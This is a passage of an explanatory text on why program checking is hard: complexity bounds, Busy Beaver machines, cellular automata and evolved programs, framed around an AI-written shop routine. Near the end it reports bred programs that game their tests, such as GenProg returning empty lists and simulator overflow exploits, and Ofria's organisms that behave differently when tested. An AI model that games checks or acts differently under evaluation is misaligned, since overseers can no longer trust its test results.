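Ten components with a hundred states each can have 10²⁰ combined states, even though a short text may fully describe each component. Engineers call this growth in the number of states *state explosion*. It is the main obstacle for *model checkers*, tools that explore a system's possible states to see whether it can reach a forbidden one.

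Exact answers are easy when there are few enough states to list. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 deterministic models with three states and found 1,850 safe and 894 unsafe. He also tried a crude but sound checker that accepts a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The share of safe models it accepted fell from 71.9% for models with three states to 47.3% for those with five.

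He also proves that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory must itself use more than m − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the length of the checker's code. If it used less, a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the checker's answer would fit into m bits, and the checker would be wrong about it.

Setting T to 2ᵐ in the budget theorem gives a program about m bits long on which the checker needs about 2ᵐ steps. But that program has to run the whole checker, so it may use far more than m bits of memory. The theorem therefore does not establish that checking takes 2ᵐ steps for programs that stay within m bits of memory. The belief that checking these programs takes exponentially many steps rests on a conjecture.

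### Which lower bounds have proofs

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes according to the resources they need. Four classes are enough for the main checking problems:

- P contains the questions that some procedure answers in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a procedure can verify in polynomial time.
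- PSPACE contains the questions that some procedure answers with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the questions that some procedure answers in at most 2 to the power of a polynomial number of steps.

Each class contains the one before it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so it is one of the hardest problems in the class.

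The standard NP-complete problem is *satisfiability*, or SAT. 许 (2026) explains it with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. In the version called 3-SAT, each rule names three switches and a position for each, and the rule is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether some combination of switch positions satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand combinations, and a few hundred switches have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

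Any such puzzle becomes a question about a program:

```python
def tidy(switches):
    if all_rules_satisfied(switches):
        delete_customer_database()
```

Every run of this program finishes quickly, so a time limit does not make the program easier to check. The program obeys the folder rule on every input exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The difficulty of checking it comes entirely from the number of inputs.

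| Checking problem | Complete for | Does a polynomial-time checker exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability: does any input make a program with short runs break the rule? | NP | No, if P ≠ NP |
| Reachability: can a finite system, described by rules instead of a list of states, ever reach a forbidden state? | PSPACE | No, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Bounded safety: does a program break the rule within T steps, with T written in binary? | EXPTIME | No |

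The last answer does not depend on an unproven assumption, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that P and EXPTIME differ. At least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXPTIME must therefore lead to a strictly larger class, but the theorem does not show which. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* proves that checking a single finite structure is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and calls the task intractable. Calling it intractable assumes that P and PSPACE differ, as most researchers believe.

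Asking for certificates does not avoid the computation time in the third row. The step number is a short certificate for a violation at step 400 billion, but verifying it means running the program that far. If every violation had a short certificate that could be verified quickly, every problem in EXPTIME would be in NP. Pérez-Acle lists whether this is true as an open question.

### The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis

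Even if P and NP differ, satisfiability might be only slightly harder than polynomial. For sharper estimates, researchers relied for 27 years on the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. In the form that *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives, it asserts that there is a constant c > 0 for which no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

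$$2^{cn}L^{O(1)},$$

where n is the number of variables (the switches) and L is the length of the formula.

The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. OpenAI checked its result in Lean. According to 许, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT produced a clearer one before publication.

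Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the difference is slight. For a million variables, log log n divided by √(log n) is about 0.97 using base-2 logarithms, so the exponent has hardly shrunk, even before counting the constant hidden in the O.

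Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm does not make any checker in use faster. The best earlier algorithms take about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes them only above roughly 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables, even with his improvements. For formulas with as many rules as variables, an easier case, the crossover is at about 2⁴²⁰ rules, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He attributes these high thresholds to the method's structure rather than its constants, and proves within his model of the computation required that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can beat the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

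The disproof does invalidate one kind of claim about checking. Under ETH, an always-correct checker for programs like `tidy` needed time exponential in the number of switches, and many other lower bounds rested on the same assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose an older and weaker replacement, the *satisfiability hypothesis*, which Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It asserts that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time

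$$O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}).$$

The new algorithms are consistent with this. Brunner and colleagues also prove a rule for applying the hypothesis to other problems. If a polynomial-time translation turns 3-SAT formulas of size s into instances of another problem of size about sᵇ, the hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve that problem in time 2 to the power of L^(1/b − ε), where L is the size of the instance and ε is any positive number. The length of `tidy` grows roughly in proportion to the size of the puzzle, so b is 1, and the hypothesis rules out checking such programs in time 2 to the power of L^(1 − ε). This is slightly weaker than the old claim, made under a different assumption, that checking them takes time exponential in L.

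A faster 3-SAT algorithm speeds up checking only if the translation from the original problem into a formula stays compact. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) notes that the speed-up carries over through translations whose formulas grow in proportion to the original problem's parameter. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a case where the usual translation is too long. Stating that a set of points in a network is connected takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the entire speed-up. A formula that describes a program's run usually grows by much more, because it needs new variables for every step.

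The other results in this section do not rely on ETH. The budget theorem, the time hierarchy theorem and the entries in the table above are the same as before October.

### P versus NP after November 2026

Whether P equals NP was still unresolved on 3 December 2026. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The blog's example of an NP problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Tens of thousands of such problems can be translated into each other, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

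AI did settle two other long-standing questions in complexity theory in November. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and has no direct effect on program checking. A day later OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had never expected a proof that this exponent is greater than 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP.

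A proof that P ≠ NP would make the first two answers in the table unconditional, because NP lies inside PSPACE. If P = NP, some polynomial-time checker would find a violating input for every program like `tidy` that has one, although the polynomial might be too large for practical use. The third answer does not depend on whether P equals NP.

### Why checkers still work on much real code

Engineers solve satisfiability problems every day. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that good tools now solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems, so a proof of NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

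One widely used method is *bounded model checking*. The checker picks a number of steps k and writes a formula that describes every possible run of that length at once:

$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}R(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k}\mathrm{Bad}(s_i).$$

The successive states of the program are s₀, s₁ and so on, written as true-or-false variables. I holds for the permitted starting states, R holds when one state leads to the next in a single step, and Bad holds when the program has done something forbidden. A SAT solver searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they give every state of a run that breaks the rule. If it proves that there are none, no input breaks the rule within k steps.

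An ordinary test uses one fixed date, but this formula can leave the date unspecified. If the shop's routine clears the customer database on 29 February, the solver can find that date without being given it. The result covers only k steps, unless the checker also shows that every run finishes within k steps or that longer runs reach no new states.

Modern solvers avoid trying every combination. A solver sets one variable, works out which other values this forces, and continues until it finishes or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a rule forbidding that combination, which can exclude a vast number of settings at once. Formulas from ordinary code suit this method because the inputs determine most of their variables, which are intermediate values, and each requirement often depends on a small part of the program. The folder rule,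 for instance, depends on how the routine builds file paths and hardly at all on how it words the summary.

Some short programs are too hard for these solvers to check. For example, a program might delete the database only if its input has a particular *hash*, a fixed-length code that a cryptographic function computes from the input. Computing a hash takes microseconds, but cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to an input that produces it.

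On simple code, even checkers that abstain when in doubt can leave few programs uncertified. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language with two registers. His sound methods certified 98.2% of them for safety and were never wrong. For confidentiality, however, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification he could establish.

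In 2009, Intel engineers reported that they had used formal verification as the main way of validating the execution cluster of the Core i7 processor, the component that carries out all of the chip's micro-instructions. They relied on symbolic simulation, which runs a design with symbols in place of particular input values, and stopped coverage-driven testing of that component. The project took about twenty person-years. A company can justify that much work on a component that ships in millions of processors, but the shop could not justify it for a routine that its AI system may rewrite next week.

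## Unforeseen behaviour in very small programs

The shop's owners may not avoid such work by keeping every routine short. An engineer can read ten lines in a minute, but a person can know every rule of a program and still have no idea what it will do, even if the program has only two rules.

### Langton's ant

In 1986 the American computer scientist Christopher Langton described a program that moves an "ant" over an endless grid of white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the square's colour and moves forward one square. The program is in effect a Turing machine with a two-dimensional tape and four states, one for each direction the ant can face.

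Suppose the ant starts on square (0, 0) facing north, where the first number counts squares to the east and the second squares to the north:

| Step | Square | Colour found | Turn | New direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | white | right | east |
| 2 | (1, 0) | white | right | south |
| 3 | (1, −1) | white | right | west |
| 4 | (0, −1) | white | right | north |
| 5 | (0, 0) | black | left | west |
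| 6 | (−1, 0) | white | right | north |

After four steps the ant has painted a two-by-two block and is back where it started. The starting square is now black, so the ant turns left for the first time.

The pattern is often symmetrical for the first few hundred steps. The symmetry then breaks down, and the ant wanders through an irregular patch of black and white squares until about step 10,000. After that it repeats a sequence of 104 steps forever, moving two squares along a diagonal each time and building a straight "highway" out of the patch. There is no sign of the highway in the first 9,000 steps.

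Experiments suggest that the ant ends up building a highway whenever the grid starts with finitely many black squares, but this is a conjecture. In 1992, Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved the weaker result that the ant never stays within a finite region, whatever the starting pattern. Their proof does not require running the program.

Suppose the ant did stay within a finite region. There would be only finitely many arrangements of colours, position and direction, and each arrangement also determines the one before it. The ant would therefore cycle through the same arrangements for ever and visit every square on its path again and again. Now take the highest row it reaches, and the rightmost square it visits in that row. Because the ant turns at every step, it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves, and so it always enters this particular square in the same way:

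- If it enters horizontally, it comes from the left and has to leave downwards. That is a right turn, so the square was white and is now black. On the next visit the ant turns left and leaves upwards, above the highest row.
- If it enters vertically, it comes from below and has to leave to the left. That is a left turn, so the square was black and is now white. On the next visit the ant turns right, beyond the rightmost square.

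Both cases contradict the choice of square, so the ant must leave every finite region.

### Rule 110

Rule 110 is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed table. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
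| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110. There are 256 such tables, and the British-American physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them all this way in the 1980s. From a single 1, Rule 110 produces these rows:

```
000001
000011
000111
001101
011111
110001
```

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram reports that this pattern takes 2,780 steps to settle into repetition.

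Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram in the 1990s, proved that Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row. He filled the row with a repeating background, across which small patterns called gliders travel at fixed speeds and change when they collide. He arranged the gliders so that their collisions carry out a *cyclic tag system*, a simple kind of program that repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a word and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the next string from a fixed list to the end. Cyclic tag systems can simulate every Turing machine, so Rule 110 can too.

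The universality of Rule 110 limits prediction in two ways. First, a Turing machine's halting can correspond to the appearance of a certain pattern of gliders, so no procedure can decide for every starting row whether a given pattern will ever appear. Second, the question remains hard even when the number of steps is limited. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that Rule 110 can simulate T steps of a Turing machine in at most a fixed power of T steps. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this implies that no method running in time polynomial in the number of digits of T can predict, for every starting row, whether a pattern appears within T steps.

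Many individual starting rows are still easy. A row of zeros stays a row of zeros for ever.

### The Busy Beaver function

Langton's ant and Rule 110 are single examples, and somebody could suspect that people picked them for being odd. In 1962 the Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a game that covers every program of a given size. As Quanta Magazine (2025) describes it, a player lists all Turing machines with n rules, discards those that never halt, and looks for the one that runs longest before halting. In the standard version each of the n rules is a state with one instruction for reading 0 and one for reading 1, and the machine starts on a tape of zeros. The *Busy Beaver function* is the length of the longest run:

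$$S(n)=\max\{\text{steps that } M \text{ takes} : M \text{ has } n \text{ states and halts}\}.$$

No procedure computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. Individual values are a different matter, and mathematicians know the first five:

| States | Possible rule tables | S(n) |
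|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |

The fifth state makes the longest run about 440,000 times longer. In the notation that researchers use, the whole text of the five-state winner is 34 characters long:

```
1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA
```

Each group of six characters gives the instructions for one state, from A to E. In state A, the machine writes 1, moves right and enters state B if it reads 0. If it reads 1, it writes 1, moves left and enters state C. The dashes mark the missing instruction at which the machine halts.

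### Settling 181 million machines

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, but nobody could rule out a longer-running one. The following year Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove that it ran the longest. An online collaboration of several hundred people, most of them without academic posts, finished the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

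The search first narrows down the 16.7 trillion rule tables, many of which differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that the machine never reaches. It starts by running a machine with an empty table and adds an instruction only when the machine reaches one that is missing, trying each possibility in turn. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt.

Each machine then passed through a series of sound checkers, which report that it halts, that it never halts, or that they cannot tell:

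| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Loop detection | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | 6,005,142 |
| Three further automatic methods | 6,617 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

Loop detection alone determined whether 96.7% of the machines halt. Some halt during the check. Others return to an earlier arrangement of tape, state and position, or repeat an arrangement further along the tape, much as Langton's ant repeats a pattern further along its highway.

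Most of the other checkers look for a set C of *configurations* (complete descriptions of tape, state and head position) with three properties: C contains the starting configuration, C contains no halting configuration, and one step from any configuration in C leads to another in C. The machine can then never leave C, so it never halts. C may be far larger than the set of configurations the machine visits, and a larger set is often simpler to describe. For the log-tidying machine on a tape without the end marker E, C can be the set of all configurations with no E under the head or to its right. The head only moves right, so it never meets an E.

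The 13 remaining machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a loop. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 10³⁵ years. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

The collaboration wrote the whole argument in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, which checks every step of a proof by computer. The Coq code performs the enumeration and runs the checkers, so readers do not have to take it on trust that every machine was covered. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), contributors completed a translation into Lean in July 2026, and Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude for most of it.

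There is now a method that can correctly determine, for every five-state machine, whether it halts when started on a blank tape. The method took decades of work and does not extend to six states.

### Why six states are harder

The best known lower bound for S(6) was 436 steps in 1964 and about 4.2 million in 1982, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which also records the current champion. A contributor known as mxdys found it in June 2025. Blanchard and colleagues state its running time as

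$$S(6) > 2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 5 .$$

Two arrows stand for a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2², or 65,536. With three arrows, 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody will ever run this machine to its end, but contributors know that it halts because they proved general rules for how its tape changes and calculated with those rules.

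Suppose the machine deletes the customer database when it would have halted. This six-state program would be unsafe, but it would pass every test anyone could run.

At least there the answer is known. For *Antihydra*, a six-state machine that contributors singled out in June 2024, nobody knows whether it halts. Its behaviour comes down to a short calculation:

$$H(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{3x}{2} & \text{if } x \text{ is even},\\[2mm] \dfrac{3x-1}{2} & \text{if } x \text{ is odd}.\end{cases}$$

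Starting from 8, this gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303 and so on. Antihydra halts exactly if, at some point in this sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. In both cases H multiplies x by one and a half and rounds down, so a version for the shop is even shorter than the Goldbach program:

```python
x, balance = 8, 0
while balance >= 0:
    balance += 2 if x % 2 == 0 else -1
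    x = 3 * x // 2
delete_customer_database()
```

The balance rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one. After the ten numbers above, it is 11.

If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, the balance would tend to climb. Let p be the probability that it ever falls one below its current level. Either the next number is odd and the fall happens at once, or it is even and the balance has to fall by three:

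$$p=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,p^3 .$$

The solution below 1 is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. In the part of the sequence computed so far, the balance has passed a billion, so the chance of halting is p raised to a power of more than a billion. Blanchard and colleagues give this chance as about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵.

That evidence is overwhelming by everyday standards, but the sequence is not random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models have predicted certain halting for machines that provably never halt. A proof seems far off, because H resembles the map in the *Collatz conjecture*, an open problem. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd x with 3x + 1 leads to 1 from every positive whole number. In 1972 John Conway proved that no procedure can answer such questions for all maps of a general Collatz-like type.

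Other machines pose problems similar to Antihydra's. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to look for arithmetic rules behind undecided machines. For each of eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed in writing, their system found a Collatz-like description and proved in Lean that the machine halts if and only if the description reaches a halting case. All eleven halting questions remain open.

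The list of undecided six-state machines is nevertheless shrinking quickly. It had 1,214 machines in BusyBeaverWiki's February 2026 bulletin and 1,104 at the end of April, when BusyBeaverWiki attributed most of the latest reduction to contributors finding that some machines were equivalent. During September the list fell from 964 to 797, and BusyBeaverWiki said the growing use of AI solvers was a large factor. By 30 October BusyBeaverWiki counted 608, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately. Those 1,303 are roughly one in 25 million of the about 33 billion machines in the full enumeration. Proving the value of S(6) requires deciding all of them, including Antihydra.

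### Machines that search for a contradiction

For some slightly larger machines, the obstacle is the axioms of mathematics rather than a hard problem in arithmetic. A *formal theory* consists of axioms and rules of deduction precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A program can therefore generate every possible proof in turn and halt if it finds one of 0 = 1. It halts if and only if the theory is inconsistent, meaning that its axioms contradict each other.

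In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The theorem applies to *ZFC*, the set theory used as the standard foundation of mathematics. So if ZFC is consistent, this program runs for ever, but nobody can prove that it does from the ZFC axioms.

In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson explains how the same reasoning limits what ZFC can prove about the Busy Beaver function. Suppose the program is a Turing machine with k states, and ZFC proves that S(k) equals some number b. Simulating the machine for b steps is a finite calculation, which ZFC can also express. If the machine is still running at the end, it never halts, and this would prove ZFC consistent from its own axioms. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(k),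 or of S(n) for any larger n.

Researchers have competed to make k small. Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states in 2016, and by August 2025 the record had fallen to 432. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, four new records of 335, 254, 230 and 215 states followed within eleven days in October 2026, most of them with help from AI systems. Much of the reduction comes from searching for a contradiction in a shorter theory that is consistent if and only if ZFC is. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the theory behind the 230-state machine seems to need just one axiom schema, a template that generates infinitely many axioms.

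The smallest machines now known for three theories are:

| Theory | States | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New Foundations, an alternative set theory weaker than ZFC | 192 | 16 November 2026 |
| ZFC | 215 | 21 October 2026 |
| ZFC with an added axiom about very large infinite sets | 493 | 25 February 2026 |

A contributor found the 192-state machine with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a BusyBeaverWiki report that theHigherGeometer quotes. *Peano arithmetic*, the usual theory of whole numbers, also cannot settle whether the machine halts, because New Foundations is stronger and a proof that New Foundations is consistent would also prove Peano arithmetic consistent.

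Nobody knows the smallest n for which the value of S(n) cannot be proved in ZFC. It is at least 6, because the value of S(5) can be proved in ZFC, and at most 215. Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20.

The program q from earlier, which acts only if a particular checker certifies it, has to be rebuilt for each checker, but the same 215-state machine works against every sound checker that relies on proofs in ZFC. If the machine deleted the database on finding a contradiction, no such checker could certify it, although nearly every mathematician would expect it to be harmless.

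### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram concluded from examples like these that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to carry out about as many steps as they do. He made this claim in a 1985 paper and at length in *A New Kind of Science*. He connected it with a broader hypothesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which almost every process that is not obviously simple performs computations of equal sophistication.

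Part of the claim has been proved. The budget theorem and the time hierarchy theorem show that no method predicts every program substantially faster than running it. Because Rule 110 is universal, this limit also applies to it, at least for well-chosen starting rows. The Principle of Computational Equivalence, however, is a hypothesis, and terms such as "obviously simple" are too vague for a theorem.

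Proving that one particular process has no shortcut is also much harder. Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, in which a cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of two things holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. When the rule starts from a single 1, the values in the centre column look random. Wolfram conjectured that finding the nth of these values always takes at least about n steps, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question. The apparent randomness is only weak evidence for his conjecture.

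A program's output can look disordered even when there is a shortcut for predicting it. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. From a random starting row, the result looks as disordered as that of Rule 30. Yet after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, each cell is 1 exactly when the two cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right differed at the start. Finding a cell's value therefore takes two lookups instead of more than a million rounds of calculation, and similar shortcuts exist for other numbers of steps.

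Many systems lie between these extremes. Dos Santos and colleagues describe Antihydra's tape with two numbers, a and b, and give exact rules for how they change. When b is 2,000, applying a rule once replaces more than three million steps of the machine. The rules make individual steps highly predictable, but they have not been enough to determine whether the machine ever halts.

### Predicting coarse features

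In a 2004 reply to Wolfram, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld argued that people rarely want to know every detail of a system. Physicists predict the flow of a river without following each molecule, and a computationally irreducible system might likewise have large-scale features that follow simple rules.

They tested this on Wolfram's 256 elementary cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell that keeps only part of the information, and searched for a simpler automaton that predicts these new cells exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110, which is universal, so even a universal system can have features that are easy to predict. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30.

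Rule 146 is a case that one can check by hand. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Divide the row into blocks of three, and write 1 for a block that reads 111 and 0 for any other. Then

$$P(f^{3}(x)) = g(P(x)),$$

where x is the row, f is one step of Rule 146, P replaces the blocks with single cells, and g is one step of Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1 before. The equation holds because under Rule 146 three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s. Three steps earlier, there must have been nine.

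This guarantees that a starting row without three adjacent 1s will never produce them, even though the system's details look chaotic. The checkers for five-state machines work similarly, since the set C also discards most of the detail but keeps enough to rule out halting.

The reply is of limited use for software because Israeli and Goldenfeld could look for whichever features happened to be predictable, whereas the shop's specification fixes the feature in advance. The average number of files a routine deletes each night may be easy to predict, but the folder rule depends on every deletion. Coarse prediction helps only if the simpler description can still be used to tell whether the program does something the specification forbids.

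### Is a short program a safe program?

A rule that accepts every program below a certain length is sound only if all those programs meet the specification. Researchers have established what all Turing machines do on a blank tape only up to five states. The six-state machines include Antihydra, whose rule table fits into seven bytes. The table of the 215-state machine takes about 525 bytes, roughly the size of a short maintenance script. Any length limit high enough to allow useful programs would also allow programs like these.

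The difficult machines do not show that short programs are usually unpredictable. They were found by exhaustive searches for extreme behaviour, and loop detection settled nearly all the others. Nobody designed the difficult machines, and Blanchard and colleagues compare them to deep-sea life that people discover only by exploring. An engineer who writes a program for others to understand can give each loop a fixed number of rounds and avoid anything whose effect is hard to explain.

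Doing so often makes the program longer. In the log-tidying routine, the engineer could add a few lines before the delete command to find the file's true location and stop the routine if it is outside `/var/log/shop`. If nothing else in the routine can delete files or move them while it runs, a checker can ignore how the rest of the program chose the file. The added lines make the folder rule easier to guarantee, although they would also make it harder to keep the program within a length limit.

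An AI system can write in this style too, but only if something in its instructions or its selection process favours it.

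## What systems that write and select their own code have done

A selection process favours programs that meet its criterion, whether or not they are easy to analyse. Researchers have recorded the output of such processes since about 1990, at first with programs only a few dozen instructions long.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Its memory, which he called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. Ray placed a single program in it, the *ancestor*, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. The ancestor found its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory that long and copied itself there.

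The simulator ran the programs in turn, a few instructions at a time, and occasionally flipped a bit at random. Once the soup was about 80% full, the simulator began removing programs, mostly old ones and those that had caused many errors. Ray set no other goal, so a type of program became common only by leaving more copies than its rivals.

Programs that could not copy themselves typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One type was 45 instructions long, and Ray explains how a single flipped bit can produce it. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marker 1100, and the whole program ends with the marker 1110. The flip turns the first marker into the second, so the program finds its "end" at the start of the copying routine, calculates its length as 45 and copies only that much.

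The short offspring has no copying routine, but Tierra lets a program read and run other programs' code, although it can write only in its own memory. When the offspring searches for the marker 1100, it may find one in a neighbour a few hundred instructions away and use that neighbour's routine to copy itself. Ray called such programs *parasites*.

Some later programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite overcame that resistance. *Hyper-parasites*, which also appeared later, had a copying routine that never returned control, so a parasite that ran it spent the rest of its processor time copying the hyper-parasite.

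Ray could identify these types because the simulator automatically saved each new type that had copied itself exactly, along with its length and its immediate ancestor. He then tested them in separate soups. The 45-instruction parasite could not reproduce alone. It settled into a stable cycle with the ancestor, but soon died out when placed between two of the resistant programs.

### Programs bred for a score

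Engineers who breed programs usually set a goal by writing a *fitness function*, a formula that scores each candidate, and let the best candidates produce most of the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions. The collection is good evidence that such surprises happen in many laboratories, but it doesn't show how often, because it includes only the most striking submissions.

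GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty programs by varying their code and favouring the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reportedly tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, but not that they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order.

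In 1997 Robert Feldt used the method to design control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. A program scored well if it stopped the plane with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, which made him suspicious. He found no error in the breeding process, so he checked the simulator. The programs were applying forces so large that the numbers no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

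Some surprises were welcome. Laura Grabowski and colleagues bred digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. But one organism got a perfect score. The researchers analysed its code and found that it counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The solution was legitimate, although it relied on the length of the trail.

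In an experiment by Charles Ofria, organisms evolved to behave differently under test than in their normal environment. He noticed because their rate of reproduction kept rising after he introduced the test, which was meant to hold it steady.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, instead started with 131,072 programs of 64 random characters each. Of the 256 possible characters, ten are instructions and nearly all the others do nothing. The instructions move two pointers, raise or lower a character's value by one, copy a character from one pointer's position to the other's, or repeat a passage.

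In each round, or *epoch*, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into a 128-character text, ran it for a limited number of steps and split it in two again. The instructions acted on the text that contained them, so a running pair could overwrite itself. The experiment had no fitness function and no rule for removing or copying programs.

To detect a takeover by self-copying programs, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defined a measure called *high-order entropy*. For a text x of n characters, it is

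$$H(x)-\frac{K(x)}{n}.$$

H measures how varied the individual characters are, and K is the length of the shortest program that prints the whole text. In random text the two terms nearly cancel. In a soup full of copies of one varied program, H stays high, but K is small because a short program can print the copies. No procedure computes K for every text, so the soup's compressed size served as an estimate.

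They ran each of four set-ups 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a low rate of mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random, with a low rate of mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
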